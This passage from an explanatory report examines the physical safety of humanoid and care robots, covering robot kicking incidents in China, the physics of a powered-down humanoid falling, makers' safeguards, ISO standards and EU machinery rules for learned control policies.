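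Researchers can run the harshest of these tests on manikins and milder versions on volunteers who know what is coming and can stop the trial. The robot can also increase the difficulty gradually. Zhang and colleagues' survey describes search methods in which a robot probes cautiously, backs off when the force exceeds a certified bound and uses what it sensed to plan the next attempt. Such a test could focus on the situations where the robot's predictions are most uncertain, as the method of Qiu and colleagues does.

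For a care robot, stress tests on manikins seem the best place to start, followed by closely supervised use in which every near miss leads to a new stress test. Together, these could show that a robot keeps its force below a chosen limit even when a sleeve catches or an arm drops. Whether that limit protects fragile skin is a medical question that can't be settled with manikins or simulations, because a manikin doesn't bruise and a simulated arm tears only at the force its programmer set.

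## Accidents, safeguards and standards for humanoid robots

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in the Urumqi Botanical Garden, in China's Xinjiang region, spun round and kicked a boy in the stomach. Many children were standing close by, and the park had put up no solid barrier, according to China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). The boy doubled over in pain but escaped serious injury, and his parents went to the police, TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as a likely Unitree G1, the same model as the hugging robot described earlier, and gives no established cause.

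If a person ordered the kick by remote control, it reveals little about learned behaviour. The best evidence that someone did is a claim by the boy's parent, who told the newspaper *Dahe Daily* that the park's manager was operating the robot. The Hong Kong reporter 林 relays the claim in *有片｜新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地 網民：家長及景區皆有責任*. The park didn't confirm it and hung up when *Dahe Daily* called, according to Sing Tao Headline's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026). The claim is plausible because a manager at another amusement park told China Newsweek that staff run such robots with a remote control, which a complete beginner can learn to use very easily.

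A robot on two legs has to correct its balance many times a second, so even under remote operation, software rather than the operator turns a command such as "spin kick" into leg movements. That software may well be learned, but its training would teach the robot how to kick without falling over, and the operator would still decide when and where it kicked. None of the reports describes a policy that made this decision.

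The reports also differ on what happened next. Sing Tao Headline reports that the robot stopped at once and backed away, whereas Mint's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public demo in China* reports that it stumbled, regained its balance and continued its routine. The difference would matter beside a bed, where a robot has to respond to an unexpected collision by changing what it is doing.

### Other injuries and near misses

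A more serious injury happened on 12 November 2025 at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. A five-year-old girl on a kindergarten trip was watching a robot that a staff member was controlling with a remote when it moved forward and kicked her in the face, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her*. She needed three stitches and lost four teeth, two of them during later treatment. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and mishandled the robot.

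After watching the museum's video several times, the girl's mother told Yangtse Evening Post that the robot took two steps and spun with one leg raised while her daughter stood still (*5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落*, 2026). The family asked for the operator's training records, the robot's operating logs and an investigation report, but said in August 2026 that nobody had provided any of them. Without the logs, outsiders can't tell whether the robot made exactly the movement the operator chose or travelled further than he intended. The parties settled later that month (Yangcheng Evening News, *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解*, 2026).

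An accident in Chengdu in February 2026 looks more like a machine fault, though China Newsweek gives no cause. A humanoid about 1.6 m tall left its preset path during a show and knocked over an elderly spectator, who suffered soft-tissue bruising.

Two more cases come from the OECD's incident monitor, whose summaries are AI-generated and therefore weaker evidence. OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026) attributes a robot's unplanned hug of a student at a dance performance in Xi'an to interference from drone signals. The student was unhurt. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a robot that kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements live. A robot that copies movements faithfully will reproduce a kick even if someone is in the way. Of these cases, this is the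 closest to learning from demonstration, although live copying involves no learned policy.

These cases aren't enough to calculate an accident rate. Analysts cited in SOL's *Robô humanoide atinge menina no rosto na China* (2026) estimate that customers installed about 15,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, over 85% of them in China, but the estimate doesn't cover how many hours the robots spend near people. Humanoid makers told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a report carried by Mint, that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. This is weak evidence that no such injury has occurred, since the Xiangyang injury took nine months to become national news.

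Viral videos can also exaggerate the danger. Sina News' *宇树机器人在中国“失控打人* (2026) traced one supposed robot attack to a marketing stunt by an Indonesian team. In Macau, a woman in her seventies went to hospital after a humanoid startled her in the street, but police told SOL's source that the robot had not touched her.

The confirmed injuries all happened at shows or tests, and a solid barrier would probably have prevented most of them, but a robot that washes someone can't work behind one.

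### Why cutting the power makes a humanoid fall

When someone cuts the power to a typical robot arm, brakes lock its joints and the arm stays in place. A two-legged humanoid stays upright only by actively correcting its balance, as Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* explains, so it falls when it loses power. Some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), and the safety engineer Michele Silva warned in the *Wall Street Journal* report that one "can fall over and crush you".

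A simple model shows how quickly this happens. Treat the robot as a uniform rod of height $L$ that pivots freely at the ankles. If it is leaning by a small angle $\theta_0$ when the motors go limp, the lean grows as

$$\theta(t)=\theta_0\cosh\!\left(\frac{t}{\tau}\right),\qquad \tau=\sqrt{\frac{2L}{3g}}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 1.7 m, $\tau$ is 0.34 seconds. A lean of 2° becomes 4.6° after half a second and 19° after a full second. If the robot weighs 80 kg, its fall releases

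$$\frac{mgL}{2}=\frac{80\times9.8\times1.7}{2}\approx670\ \text{J}$$

and its head reaches the floor at about 7 m/s. A real robot's knees would fold, which changes the shape of the fall, but gravity still supplies most of that energy.

This fall releases more than 1,300 times the 0.5 J limit of the energy filter in the earlier example. Weak motors don't reduce that energy, because it comes from the robot's weight.

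An emergency stop for a humanoid has to bring it into a stable position, for instance by making it kneel or sit, before cutting the power. This takes time, and the joints, sensors and balance software have to keep working until the robot is down. If someone presses the button because the balance software has failed, the robot can't rely on that software to sit down.

The problem is harder in personal care. A robot washing someone in bed may be leaning over them, so even a short fall could bring its chest down on theirs. It may also be holding up the person's leg, which would drop if the robot fell.

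### What makers say they do instead

Several companies described their safeguards at a trade fair in Chicago, but the *Wall Street Journal* report in Mint cites no independent tests of their claims.

The German company Neura Robotics makes a two-legged humanoid, 4NE1, that weighs 176 pounds (80 kg). Neura's founder, David Reger, says that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance, and if it can't, it collapses straight down onto itself. That should protect a factory worker standing a metre away, whom a toppling robot could hit, but it would do much less to protect a patient underneath the robot.

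Dexmate, a California company, builds its robots on wheels instead of legs. The wheeled base holds the battery and electronics, which keeps the centre of mass low, and co-founder Yuzhe Qin says such a robot "will not fall". A heavy enough load held in front of the base would still tip it. If the robot weighs 100 kg and its centre of mass is 25 cm behind the front edge of its base, its weight resists tipping with a torque of 100 × 9.8 × 0.25 = 245 N·m. A load of about 36 kg (350 N) held 70 cm in front of that edge would be enough to tip it. That is much more than the weight of an adult's leg but less than the weight of a whole adult.

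Even so, wheels look like the better choice for robots that care for people in bed. A wheeled robot can lose power without falling, as long as brakes hold its arms in place. None of the robots that washed, dressed or fed people in the earlier experiments needed legs.

Other makers limit what the motors can do. Brad Porter, chief executive of Cobot, says that his company's wheeled robots move at walking speed and lack a crushing grip, so they don't put much energy into their surroundings. A motor too weak to crush a hand protects people even if all the software fails. The robot's weight still matters, because a 100 kg robot rolling at a walking speed of 1.4 m/s carries 98 J of kinetic energy.

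Nvidia offers a separate safety system that checks sensor data for hazards and stops the robot if necessary. Fort Robotics adds information from sensors mounted around the workspace. A separate safety computer can keep working if the main one crashes. But if it has to recognise people and judge their posture, it may need its own trained network, which would have the same weakness in unfamiliar situations as the policy it supervises.

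Agility Robotics, whose humanoids already work in a car-parts factory, still keeps them inside a Plexiglas cage.

### Which standards apply

Robot safety standards generally require a designer to list the hazards, estimate each risk and reduce it. Designers usually reduce some of the risk with safety functions, such as a speed limit or an emergency stop, that must work reliably whatever the rest of the controller does. A learned policy can be kept separate from these functions, but the designer must then show that they limit the harm its mistakes can cause.

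ISO 10218, whose current edition dates from 2025, is the main standard for industrial robots. BSI, the British standards body, says it covers industrial robots and their integration into a workplace, but not the risks that come from a robot moving around. It therefore leaves out the main danger of a humanoid, and it isn't written for bathrooms or bedrooms.

ISO 13482 fits care robots, such as one that washes people, much better than the industrial standard does. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots. A second edition, which was in ISO's approval phase in June 2026, widens the scope to service robots in personal and commercial use. Its safety requirements take physical contact into account, and it adds information on functional safety, meaning the reliability of the control functions that prevent harm.

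A new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that have to balance. Work on it began in July 2025, according to Novanta, a component supplier that takes part, and ISO still listed it as a committee draft in June 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reports that the expert panel expects to publish it by mid-2028. The draft covers only robots in industrial environments. DIN, the German standards body, lists hazards that the draft leaves out, including hazards related to specific hygiene requirements, which would matter for a robot that works with soap, water and broken skin. A humanoid carer could therefore fall under one standard for contact with people and another, written for industrial settings, for balance.

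In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather argues that existing standards overlook both balance and interaction with untrained users. A patient at home is an untrained user who may also be unable to move away from the robot. Sárosi's review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), also found that standards lag behind the technology.

Another draft, from ISO, would set general requirements for humanoid robot datasets, including their quality, security and privacy, from planning to disposal. Such rules could make developers record where their demonstrations came from, but they can't supply data that the demonstrations lack.

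### Machine learning in European machinery law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, was to apply from January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess systems before sale if they ensure a safety function through machine learning with fully or partially "self-evolving" behaviour. It is debatable whether this includes a network that no longer changes after training.

Whether a learned component is a safety function depends on what it does. Suppose a trained policy moves a sponge, and a fixed torque limit in separate electronics keeps the force safe. The limit is the safety function, and it contains no machine learning. If the arm instead yields only when a trained classifier labels a contact as a spasm, protection from injury depends on the classifier, and there is a strong case for treating it as a safety function.

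The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since changed how machinery law fits with the EU's AI Act. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). To prevent the two sets of rules from overlapping, lawmakers moved machinery to "a sectoral approach", in the words of the recital quoted by EUROGIP. The AI Act's full requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

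Those requirements include data governance, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. They would have been useful in Xiangyang, where the family asked for logs and the public learned of the injury nine months after it happened. Their value for care will depend on how the Commission words them. For example, a rule that training data must be representative would be hard to meet for frail patients, because most of the experiments excluded them.

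Before the amendment was adopted, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised that manufacturers must assess risks against current technical standards until harmonised standards exist. To avoid liability, they must also take account of the state of science and technology.

### Can a fixed layer contain a learned policy?

Existing risk assessment can handle a learned policy if the assessor assumes that the policy may output any command. The assessor then needs to examine only what the robot can do after a conventional layer has restricted those commands. In an earlier example, caps on stiffness and position error limited the steady spring force to 6 N. If reliable electronics enforce both caps, the assessor can judge whether 6 N is acceptable without understanding the network. Developers can also retrain the policy without repeating that part of the assessment.

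This is a strong argument for a robot that carries boxes, because the layer can stop it before it reaches anyone. In a bath, the layer has to let the robot touch the person, so it can't prevent harm done within the permitted force. Forty strokes at 6 N over a wound could do harm. An autonomous robot will probably rely on a trained network to recognise the wound. The fixed layer limits how hard the robot presses but doesn't check whether the network has recognised the right place.

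A force limit low enough to make every contact harmless would prevent the robot from doing some tasks. For example, a robot limited to the light forces of a sponge bath couldn't turn anyone over. If the limit instead varies with the task and the body part, the safety layer needs information about both.

The case is even weaker for robots with legs. A filter can reject an arm movement and hold the arm still, but if it rejects a step that the robot needs for balance, the robot falls. The conventional layer would need its own way to keep the robot upright or lower it safely from any posture it might reach while bent over a bed holding a person's limb.

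Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports a related objection from Erikk Cass of the company iMerit. Cass argues that if a robot has to fall back on collision avoidance, something earlier in its decisions has already gone wrong. He wants makers to show that their robots learn continually from failures. Continual learning would help with rare household situations, but each update could also introduce new mistakes, which makes a fixed limit more valuable.

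An assessor could therefore accept a proven force limit as protection against crushing by the arm, and ask for tests of how the learned system handles the remaining dangers. The robot falling over is a separate problem, and the simplest solution for a robot that works beside a bed is a base that stays upright without power.
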